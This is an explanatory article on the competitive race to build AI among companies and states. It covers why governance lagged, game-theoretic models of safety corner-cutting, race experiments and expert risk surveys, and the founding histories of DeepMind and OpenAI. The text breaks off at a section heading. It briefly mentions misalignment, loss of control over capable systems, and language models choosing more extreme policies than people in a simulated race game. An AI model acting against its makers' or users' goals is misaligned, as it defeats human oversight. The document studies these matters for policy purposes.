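# The race to AI among companies and states, and why governance came second

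## What the race to AI was and what governing it would have meant

The race to AI is the competition among companies and among states to lead in developing and using artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks such as recognising images, using language and solving problems. It began in earnest after 2012, and by 2025 private investors in the United States alone were putting more than $280 billion a year into it. Governments published strategies for leading in AI years before most of them passed laws about it, and companies often released products before arguing about who should check them.

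### Why AI became worth fighting over

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, entered a program in ImageNet, a yearly contest in which software names the objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. The program was a neural network, which is made of layers of simple calculations whose settings a computer adjusts over many examples until the answers are right. The idea was decades old, but the Toronto group made it work at scale by using many layers (hence "deep learning"), more than a million labelled photographs, and graphics chips made for video games, which did the arithmetic fast enough.

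The result changed what a company needed in order to compete. Earlier image software had relied heavily on features that experts designed by hand, which rivals could read about and copy. Deep learning improved as engineers gave it more examples and more computing power, both of which cost money. Skilled researchers were also expensive, because few people yet knew how to train large networks well. Google hired the three Toronto researchers in 2013 by buying the company they had just set up. An early lead also looked as if it might last, because more users meant more data and revenue, which paid for more chips and attracted more researchers.

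The first companies in the race already had money and data. In the United States they were Google (which bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014), Facebook (now Meta) and Microsoft, and in China they were Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. OpenAI (founded in San Francisco in 2015), Anthropic (founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021), Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek joined later. Companies that develop the most capable general models of their time are called frontier companies.

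Among states, the United States and China lead. American organisations produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese ones produced 30, though China led in publications and patents, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. A state that wants to win depends on companies it does not own. Companies built over 90% of the year's notable models. The American government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while private investors put in $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

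### A race among companies and a race among states

Companies compete for users, revenue and researchers, and some compete to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. States compete for economic growth and military strength. In *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) collected the language governments used. China's 2017 plan aimed at world leadership. The European Union's 2018 strategy set out to "lead the way in developing and using AI for good and for all", and a 2019 American executive order to "accelerate the nation's leadership in AI". Smuha observed that every country wanted to lead and claimed to be ahead already in something, whether talent, start-ups or hardware. Because there was no agreed definition of AI, a government could count more things as AI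 to support its claim. This is a reason to be somewhat careful with the race narrative, the public claim that a race exists and that one's own side must win it.

Companies and governments also used each other's race to justify their own. A company that dislikes a proposed rule can say that it would help China, presenting a commercial objection as a patriotic one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities, and warned that such copies could end up in military and surveillance systems. The warning may well be right, but it also shows how easily a business dispute becomes a security matter. Governments, in turn, treat their companies' success as the nation's own. In January 2025 the White House hosted the announcement of Stargate, a data-centre venture by OpenAI and its partners with a planned budget of $500 billion. That December, an executive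 order against state AI laws gave its aim, as quoted by Stanford HAI, as to "enhance the United States' global AI dominance".

The difference matters because law can do much more about a race between companies than about one between states. A parliament can bind every company on its territory at once, so none loses ground at home by obeying, and foreign rivals must also comply to sell there. No authority can do that to states, and treaties bind only the governments that join them. Describing a contest between companies as one between nations therefore treats it as the kind that law is least able to control.

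### Governance, ethics statements and safety work

Governance means the laws, standards, institutions and binding company rules that control how people build and use AI. An ethics statement is weaker because it sets out values such as fairness or transparency, but an organisation that ignores it usually faces no penalty. AI safety is the technical and organisational work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a brief from a policy centre at Georgetown University, uses the term mainly for technical research, as opposed to legal, political or social research.

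If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, working out how to test for that is safety work. A sentence on the company's website about benefiting humanity is an ethics statement. Governance would be a rule that requires the company to run the test before release, show somebody the result, and hold the model back if the result is bad. A frontier safety policy, in which a company writes down which dangerous capabilities will trigger which safeguards, is one borderline case. It works as governance only to the extent that something holds the company to it, and the company can usually change it.

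Smuha defines regulation broadly, as any means of intentionally influencing or constraining behaviour. Following the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig, she treats law as only one such means, alongside social norms, the market and the design of the technology. A government that passes no law has therefore still made a choice, because it has left the matter to the other three. On that view, the governments that put off AI law in the 2010s temporarily handed many of the decisions to the companies, whether or not they meant to.

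### The race to regulate

Smuha's main claim is that the race to AI set off a race to AI regulation. Suppose country A passes requirements for AI systems, and its companies learn to meet them. Companies in country B that want to sell in A must meet them too. This adds a cost that purely domestic competitors in B don't have, so the exporters lobby their government for similar rules. B ends up copying A, and the rest of its companies start adapting late. The argument holds only if A is a large market open to foreign trade. This fits the EU, whose General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018 and inspired similar laws in many other countries.

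Competition between governments can also become a race to the bottom, in which each one lowers its standards for fear of losing business to laxer countries. In theory, competition between governments produces good rules only if they can see how well foreign rules work and change course quickly, if companies can move cheaply to the country whose rules suit them, and if one country's lax rules do little harm to others. Smuha doubted that AI met these conditions. A country that exports tools for election meddling or cyber-attacks, for instance, suffers none of the damage at home. Still, she judged that the race to the bottom was not yet fully under way, because governments and companies had come to believe that people would not adopt AI they did not trust.

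By then, governments had produced mostly guidelines. When she reviewed their progress again in *Biden, Bletchley, and the emerging international law of AI* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), she cited binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms (2022), deepfakes (2023) and generative AI (2023), as well as European and Canadian bills in progress.

Events since then have fit the thesis less well. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. That month the new American administration revoked its predecessor's order on AI safety, which had required developers of the most powerful systems to share their test results with the government. In February the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries supported. The thesis had a weakness from the start, because a government that regulates in the expectation that rules will help it win has little reason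 to keep them once it expects them to hold it back.

### How governance ranked

Several counts show roughly how much attention safety and governance received. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences based on their titles and abstracts. It defined safety narrowly, as work on the misuse of highly capable systems, loss of control over them and similar dangers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* applied a similar method to three leading machine-learning conferences. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown covers AI research in general and counts almost anything related to safety. ETO published its older estimate in *The state of global AI safety research* and its newer one in *Still a drop in the bucket*.

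| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, ten AI conferences | 0.5% (2020) | 6.4% (2025) | Silva |
| Safety papers, three machine-learning conferences | 0.3% (2019) | 8.3% (2026, two of the three) | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* |
| Safety's share of all AI research, broad definition | 2% (2017–2022) | 2% (2018–2023) | ETO |
| AI laws passed in G20 countries, per year | 0 (2016) | 11 (2025) | Stanford HAI |
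| AI laws passed by US states, per year | under 10 (2020) | 150 (2025) | Stanford HAI |

By Silva's count, safety's share of conference papers was still 1.5% in 2023 but rose to 4.0% in 2024, after ChatGPT had made the race public. ETO's flat 2% is compatible with this rise, since its data stop in 2023 and AI research as a whole was growing too. None of these figures include work that companies keep private. They also cover little research on governance, as only 26 of the 2,328 safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* concern policy. ETO's *AI safety* data show that articles with Chinese authors grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024 and those with American authors by 66%, though the American total remained much larger (11,829 against 6,772, in English-language work).

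China's 2022 rules, among the first binding ones aimed at a particular kind of AI, came roughly a decade after the ImageNet result. The first bans in the EU's AI Act took effect in February 2025, and that September California passed a law requiring developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols. The number of laws is a crude measure of governance. Stanford HAI credits China with only one, presumably because it does not count regulators' rules as legislation, but it does count Japan's 2025 act, which exists largely to promote AI.

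*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides a first baseline for companies. It searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged none, and the estimate for the top 1,000 is 62%. None of the top 100 mentioned the danger of developers or states racing at the expense of safety, which 272 experts in a companion survey rated among the most severe. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose models, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the goals of its makers or users. Companies may be addressing risks they don't mention, and 71 of the 100 reported some measure against AI risks. The sample also excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, whose shares were not publicly traded.

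These numbers can make the neglect look worse than it was. Smuha lists liability, data protection, consumer, competition, health and procurement law among the fields that already applied to AI, and a bank that turned down borrowers because of their race could not use its software as an excuse. There is even a case for relying on existing law alone, since a rule against a harm applies whatever tool caused it. A rule about "AI" needs a definition, which nobody has agreed on, and may only push companies to do the same thing with other software. Governments also acted through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which adopted AI principles in May 2019. A month later the G20, whose members include the United States, China and Russia, endorsed a set that drew on them. Microsoft and IBM had themselves called for binding rules.

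Older laws already applied to AI, which is why governance came second rather than not at all. But they mostly covered what people did with a system, often after the harm was done. Before 2023, hardly any law required developers of general-purpose models, which the frontier companies were racing to build, to test them for dangerous abilities before release or to disclose the results.

### Five explanations for the delay

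Several of the usual explanations for why governance came second can be true at once. The technology seemed too immature to regulate. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group wrote that "little evidence is available to inform policy-making". Competition left no room for precautions, because anyone who stopped to take them would lose to someone who did not. A rival state seemed worse than an unregulated company at home. Those who profited from speed resisted rules, and they had growing access to lawmakers. By Stanford HAI's count, industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 13% in 2017–2018 to 37% in the Congress that opened in 2025. Governments also lacked the knowledge and staff to write good rules or enforce them.

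These explanations predict different behaviour. If immaturity was the reason, the delay should have ended as evidence of harm came in. If the reason was too few staff, there should be missed deadlines and unenforced laws. If competition was the reason, companies should loosen their precautions when a rival pulls ahead and accept rules that bind the rival equally. A company that fights even those rules is probably protecting its profits. Competition is also the easiest of the five explanations to use as an excuse, since it puts the blame on somebody else. A leader's claim that rivals left no choice is therefore weaker evidence than what that leader did when a rival slowed down, or when a rule would have bound everyone.

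## Why competitors cut safety even when they would rather not

The people running a company may drop precautions they would all like to keep. They only have to believe that a rival will otherwise finish first and that they would lose a lot by coming second. Since 2013, researchers have used mathematical models, experiments and role-playing games to study how strong this pressure is and what weakens it.

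### What companies and states gain by being first

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper from OpenAI, describes the incentives AI companies face. The first company to sell a new kind of system can patent its methods or keep them secret, and its customers get used to the product and find it hard to switch. It can also buy up chips and data and hire researchers before its rivals need them. Careful development costs money because it requires running tests and studying the likely effects on society. But the delay is often a bigger problem for the company, because it can let a rival gain all these advantages first.

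Researchers tend to join the leading laboratories. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes how DeepMind had gathered so many talented people by 2019 that their breakthroughs attracted more. OpenAI and Anthropic later ended its near-monopoly on talent, but the best researchers still wanted to work with one another, at whichever laboratories were making the most exciting advances.

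The need for funding creates similar pressure. Several AI start-ups raised enormous sums in the early 2020s because investors were excited about what the latest models could do, but the leading ones still needed larger partners (Microsoft for OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon for Anthropic). A start-up that spends six months on safety tests will probably have less to show at its next funding round than one that spends those months improving its model.

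States want growth and military strength, and they fear being overtaken. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how AI that does research could speed up technology and the economy enough to upset the balance of power. Some analysts worry that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence without gaps, and so cancel out a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligent system. A government may not want to wait and see who is right, though. At the extreme lies a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. If one state hurries because it fears that outcome, its hurry gives the others reason to fear the same thing. (Whether China is really racing the United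 States to that point is a separate question.)

States also want to set the standards that others follow. This is a weaker reason to hurry, and it is partly a reason to regulate instead. A country whose companies lead can hope that foreigners will adopt its technical standards, but a law can spread abroad without that lead, as the GDPR did.

### Who pays for an accident

In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the cars' buyers. Askell and colleagues expect unsafe AI to endanger people other than its buyers too, often to a greater degree. For example, a biased program that advises courts on whom to release before trial harms defendants rather than the courts that bought it. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality. A company will spend too little on preventing this harm unless it is made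 to pay for it, and because no court can make a company pay more than it has, any damage beyond that amount costs the company nothing extra.

Drug companies also gain a lot from reaching the market early, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety, most likely because regulators, courts and customers make them bear the cost of failures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws the same comparison and finds these mechanisms largely missing for AI. Most AI applications need no approval before sale, liability law is underdeveloped, and customers can't easily judge how safe a system is.

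This explains why a company would spend less on safety than the public would like, but a monopolist would do that too. Competition also makes companies spend less than they themselves would like. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly divides the pressure to hurry into impatience for future profits, risk that falls on others, and the contest itself.

### The Racing to the Precipice model

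*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) isolates the second problem in a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

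A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range from 0 to μ, so skill matters more when μ is higher. Dropping every precaution improves a team's position in the race by at most 1, which is a lot if μ is 1 and much less if μ is 4.

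Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the best team leads the second-best by Δ. If the leader picks safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by going below s − Δ. Its system would then be safe with a probability of just under s − Δ, so that is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it gets 1 − e with probability s. Overtaking therefore pays when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or more simply s > Δ/e.

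The leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, but anything higher would tempt the runner-up to overtake. Once the lead Δ is at least as large as e, the leader can choose complete safety. It therefore chooses a safety level of s = min(1, Δ/e).

Take a leader with capability 0.7, a runner-up with 0.5, and enmity of 0.5. The lead is 0.2, so the leader picks a safety level of s = 0.4, and there is a 60% chance of disaster. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the runner-up's is 0.2. If both had been completely safe, the same team would have won, with payoffs of 1 and 0.5. Both teams would have preferred that, but it isn't stable, because the runner-up could then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8. The result with s = 0.4 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

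The average risk depends on how often each lead occurs. With two teams, the probability density of a lead Δ is 2(μ − Δ)/μ², so short leads are the most common. The average chance of disaster is the integral of this density times the risk, 1 − Δ/e, over all leads too short for complete safety. For μ = 1 and e = 1, this is the integral of 2(1 − Δ)² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3, or 67%. With e = 0.5, the leader is completely safe in a quarter of races, and the average falls to 5/12, or 42%. With μ = 4 and e = 1, it is 11/48, or 23%.

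Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Importance of skill and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
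| μ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A team in that position has to pick one level of safety for all cases. Lowering it slightly would change the winner only if the teams were almost tied, but it would add danger to every race the team was going to win anyway. When capabilities vary widely, near-ties are rare, so the team takes every precaution. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rivals are weak too. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the top two cut corners if they are close, however strong they both are.

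The middle row is an exception to the idea that more information always makes things worse. When enmity is low, full information is safer than partial information, because a leader that can see it is well ahead can relax.

These percentages depend on two simplifying assumptions, an even spread of capabilities and a straight-line trade-off between safety and speed, so they aren't forecasts. The direction of each effect is more useful. More enmity always raises the risk, and so does a technology for which cutting corners matters more than skill. More teams usually raise it too, and going from two teams to five increases the 23% to 45%.

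### One winner and one finish line

The model has a single winner, but in many industries later entrants do better than the pioneer because they can copy its research and learn from its mistakes about what customers want. Askell and colleagues accept that this may also be true of AI, which would give companies less reason to cut corners. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and represents the winner's advantage as a number W between 0 and 1. A country that loses safely gets a payoff of 1 − W, so W is equivalent to enmity. When W is small enough, self-interest can lead both countries to a moratorium.

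The race may also have no finish line, with each AI company trying to stay ahead and none winning for good. In such a race no lead is secure, but companies that compete repeatedly can reward each other's restraint and punish a lack of it, which they could not do in a one-off race.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other. If the risk is high, only holding back is stable.

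Whether a risk counts as low depends on profits. Suppose the risk is constant, and both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and by 5% if they kept pace with safety research. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, racing together is worth more to them than holding back together unless the risk is above about 5% a year. At 4% a year, the chance of disaster within a decade is about one in three, and two firms interested only in profit would still prefer to race. The model includes only the firms' own losses, so firms that also cared about everyone else's would hold back at a lower level of risk.

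Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. If a firm can hide its latest progress for a while, it can build a longer lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking a truce more attractive. The two results are compatible because they depend on whether teams can react to each other. In the 2013 model, each team makes one final choice, so seeing a rival close behind can only provoke a sprint. When teams can react, seeing the rival lets them enforce restraint. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds effects in both directions even for a single race between states, because openness can reveal that rivals are either close or far apart. Disclosing companies' capabilities is therefore likely to help if there is an agreement to protect, and may do harm if there isn't.

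The third assumption is that safety work always slows development. Part of safety work is making a system reliably do what its makers intended, which customers will pay for. The assumption fits better for precautions that customers never notice, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. It also doesn't have to hold for every precaution because, as Askell and colleagues point out, safety work can add some speed and still go unfunded if the same money would add more speed elsewhere.

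*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds, like the 2013 model, that more competitors lead to less emphasis on safety. Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts it towards speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. The paper's remedies include consolidation, much as Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, but this would leave fewer companies holding more of the power.

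### When trust is enough and when rules help

In 2026, frontier companies described their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by cutting corners whatever its rivals do. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that description, and several models of the race don't fit it either. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the danger is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if and only if its rivals stopped. Firms in that position could stop without any change in what they want, as long as they knew the others would stop too.

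According to Askell and colleagues, a company should develop carefully if its expected payoff from care is higher than from carelessness, given how likely it thinks its rival is to be careful. Suppose, for illustration, that a company gets 10 if both are careful, 8 if it alone is careless, 4 if both are careless, and 0 if it alone is careful. It should then be careful only if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above two-thirds. If a regulator fines carelessness by 2, the payoffs of 8 and 4 fall to 6 and 2, and the threshold falls to one-third. The fine is too small to make care the better choice whatever the rival does, but it halves the trust a company needs. If a company got 12 instead of 8 for being the only careless one, no amount of trust would be enough without a rule.

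Companies can supply some of this themselves. American nuclear operators run a joint body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. The chemical industry has a similar programme called Responsible Care. Experts generally consider the nuclear body more successful, possibly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, backs it and can impose penalties. If so, self-regulation works best when it isn't purely voluntary.

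Rules can also do harm, and *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) tried to identify when. It simulated a population of developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns most. Unsafe developers work faster but may lose everything. Suppose that the final prize is close and far outweighs earnings along the way, and that unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. If all developers are unsafe, they reach the prize in two-thirds of the time, and as a group they gain from this as long as the chance of losing everything is below 33% (1 − 1/1.5). But an unsafe developer who races a safe one takes the whole prize, and this extra reward makes unsafe work spread through the population unless the chance of losing everything exceeds 78% (1 − 1/4.5).

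When the risk of ruin is between 33% and 78%, developers would all be better off if everyone worked safely, but they end up cutting safety, so a rule that enforces it helps them. Above 78%, fear of ruin keeps them careful without a rule. Below 33%, a rule only makes them slower and poorer. If the prize is far away, developers can instead be more cautious than is good for them.

This is the best theoretical case for leaving a race alone, and price wars give it some everyday support, since companies would rather avoid them but customers gain. But Han and colleagues count only the developers' welfare. If other people bore part of the damage and a regulator counted that harm too, the lower limit would fall well below 33%. Adding competitors also widens the range in which rules help. A regulator also has to know roughly how high the risk is, and Askell and colleagues thought in 2019 that neither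 companies nor regulators could measure it well.

### Experiments and role-played races

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simulated AI race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5 and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of ending the race. Unsafe steps raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

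The researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, and that people's general attitude to risk would show in their choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose unsafe steps about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the rival in the previous round, which raised the odds by roughly 80%. The effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes unsafe choices more likely, is less certain. It was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Both findings come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their original predictions failed. Still, people who respond to what their rival did are not behaving as a prisoner's dilemma would suggest. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave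 the same game to language models, which followed more extreme policies than people did.

Role-played games come closer to the real situation but allow much less control. In Intelligence Rising, players act as the American and Chinese governments and as companies such as Alphabet or Baidu, all trying to build AI that would transform society. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their conclusions from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Players running companies generally stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams frequently reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, whereas the 2013 model has a single winner. Sometimes the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Cooperation usually happened only when governments imposed it, and even then players often deceived one another.

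These games are weak evidence of what real companies would do. The three people who ran them also helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many of the players already worked on AI or were training to. Some results also follow from the game's design. Governments kept falling behind the technology, for instance, but the designers had built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The gap between what players told governments and what they did inside their companies is more interesting, because the rules did not obviously require it.

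### How experts rate the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey of 272 experts that accompanied *Unmitigated?*. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after reading one another's reasons. "Competitive dynamics", the paper's term for racing at the expense of safety, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tying for first place with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

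The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies added no new precautions against AI risks. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. These thresholds are very different, and $100 billion is less than the industry attracts in investment each year, so 16.6% is not an estimate of the chance of mass deaths.

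With practical and cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell by more than half, to 7%, while the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by less than half, from 21.5% to 12%. The experts may have thought that racing is easier to deal with than the capabilities. But the survey didn't specify the precautions, so they may have had quite different policies in mind. When the experts named their three greatest concerns, competition was not among the five most common answers, perhaps because a race does its damage by making other risks worse. One of those five was the concentration of power, which scored 3.47 for severity, almost the same as competition. Merging the competitors would therefore reduce one danger but add to another that the experts consider about as serious.

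The experts surveyed also considered users and the public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but gave most of the responsibility for preventing them to governments and the developers of general-purpose models. Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action by developers will not be enough, because a developer that slows down bears the full competitive disadvantage while the benefit goes mostly to other people.

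## DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic: companies founded on safety that joined the race, 2010–2021

People who feared what AI might do founded three of the companies that now lead the race. DeepMind's founders hoped to build AGI carefully before anyone else did. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google, which had bought DeepMind. Some OpenAI researchers later left to start Anthropic because they disliked where OpenAI was heading. Hardly any law covered what these companies were building, so their founders set up private controls, such as an ethics board or a cap on profits.

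### DeepMind's terms for selling to Google

Demis Hassabis, a British neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build AGI at a time when few investors took the idea seriously, and the Silicon Valley investor Peter Thiel provided most of their first £2 million. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), the founders believed that their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Suleyman saw no contradiction between building AGI and worrying about its risks, since the aim was to "mitigate the downsides" of AI, not to stop it. Elon Musk also invested, after Hassabis told him that superintelligent machines could follow people to Mars.

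Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind after Geoffrey Hinton and his two students put their new company up for auction in 2012. Baidu had first offered $12 million. DeepMind joined the bidding but soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million. If large companies would pay that much for three researchers, DeepMind could not expect to keep its own. DeepMind still had plenty of cash and a plan to fund its research by making games, according to *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 investigation for the magazine *1843*. Competition for researchers, more than a shortage of money, seems to have made Hassabis sell.

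DeepMind's founders set two conditions for a sale: the buyer could not put the company's technology to military use, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI. According to Metz and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. Google accepted them and bought DeepMind in January 2014, for $600 million according to Hodson or $650 million according to Metz and colleagues. The Oxford Martin School reports that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, also believed that Google's offer was not the highest and that the promised board helped decide the sale, though he had not seen the negotiations. The founders' willingness to give up money for oversight suggests that their concern about safety was sincere.

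The two companies wrote the promise into a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that it gave the board solid legal control over DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that came to exist. As Hodson describes it, though, the contract apparently gave the board much less say over the systems that DeepMind was making for Google in the meantime. All three founders reportedly had seats on the board, but the companies kept the list of members secret.

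DeepMind was more open about its work for British hospitals, for which it appointed a review panel with public members. The panel first met in June 2016 and planned to report every year. But a public regulator, the information commissioner, found that one of the partner hospitals had broken the law in handling patients' data. The commissioner had an existing data protection law to enforce, while no regulator had a similar job for AGI.

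DeepMind's managers also spent years trying to win legal independence from Google, with little to bargain with except their researchers' loyalty. In 2017 DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million. Its leaders proposed a partial spin-out or a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. Hassabis had asked for an independent board in 2013, but he now told his staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work (Fudzilla, 2021).

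In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of DeepMind and became chairman. Sen (2026) writes in *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* that his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Google's chief executive, and that employees saw the change as a transfer of power from London to California. Employees also described a bruising internal fight over defence contracts, 12 years after the founders made a ban on military use a condition of the sale to Google.

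### Why Altman and Musk started OpenAI

In 2015 Sam Altman was running Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds start-ups. On 25 May he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and the people who built it would be paid as if they worked at a start-up. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong.

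Altman promised in the same message that the project would "aggressively support all regulation". A month later, however, he advised Musk to wait until the new laboratory had got going before releasing a letter on regulation. This was only a letter, and he may have had a short delay in mind, but his advice put starting the laboratory ahead of publicly supporting regulation.

Altman proposed that, in the meantime, a five-person board decide what "the good of the world" required whenever this wasn't obvious. Its members would be Altman himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. By November he was planning bylaws that would require the board's consent before any technology that might endanger humanity could leave the laboratory.

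Musk had his own reasons for wanting a rival to Google. At his birthday party in July 2015 he argued with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who imagined many kinds of intelligence competing until the best one won. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page accused him of favouring his own species. A few weeks later, DeepMind's ethics board held its first meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Hassabis had hoped to prevent a race by gathering the best AI developers into one team. According to *The Infinity Machine*, a book about him quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, he felt that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans at that meeting and then double-crossed him.

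OpenAI's founders compared themselves with Google from the start. In November 2015 Musk said they should announce a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He promised to cover whatever other donors did not. He actually gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

On 11 December, the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join. The next day OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each, from the $175,000 it had first offered. Two months later Musk told Greg Brockman, who ran the laboratory day to day, to pay even more, or OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind". He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news",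 because he thought its philosophy was one mind to rule the world.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this is a race with high enmity, in which a team dreads a rival's win almost as much as a disaster. Musk worried less about whether DeepMind took enough precautions than about what its owners would do with a system that worked, and no amount of testing by DeepMind would have reassured him about that.

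### The fight over control in 2017

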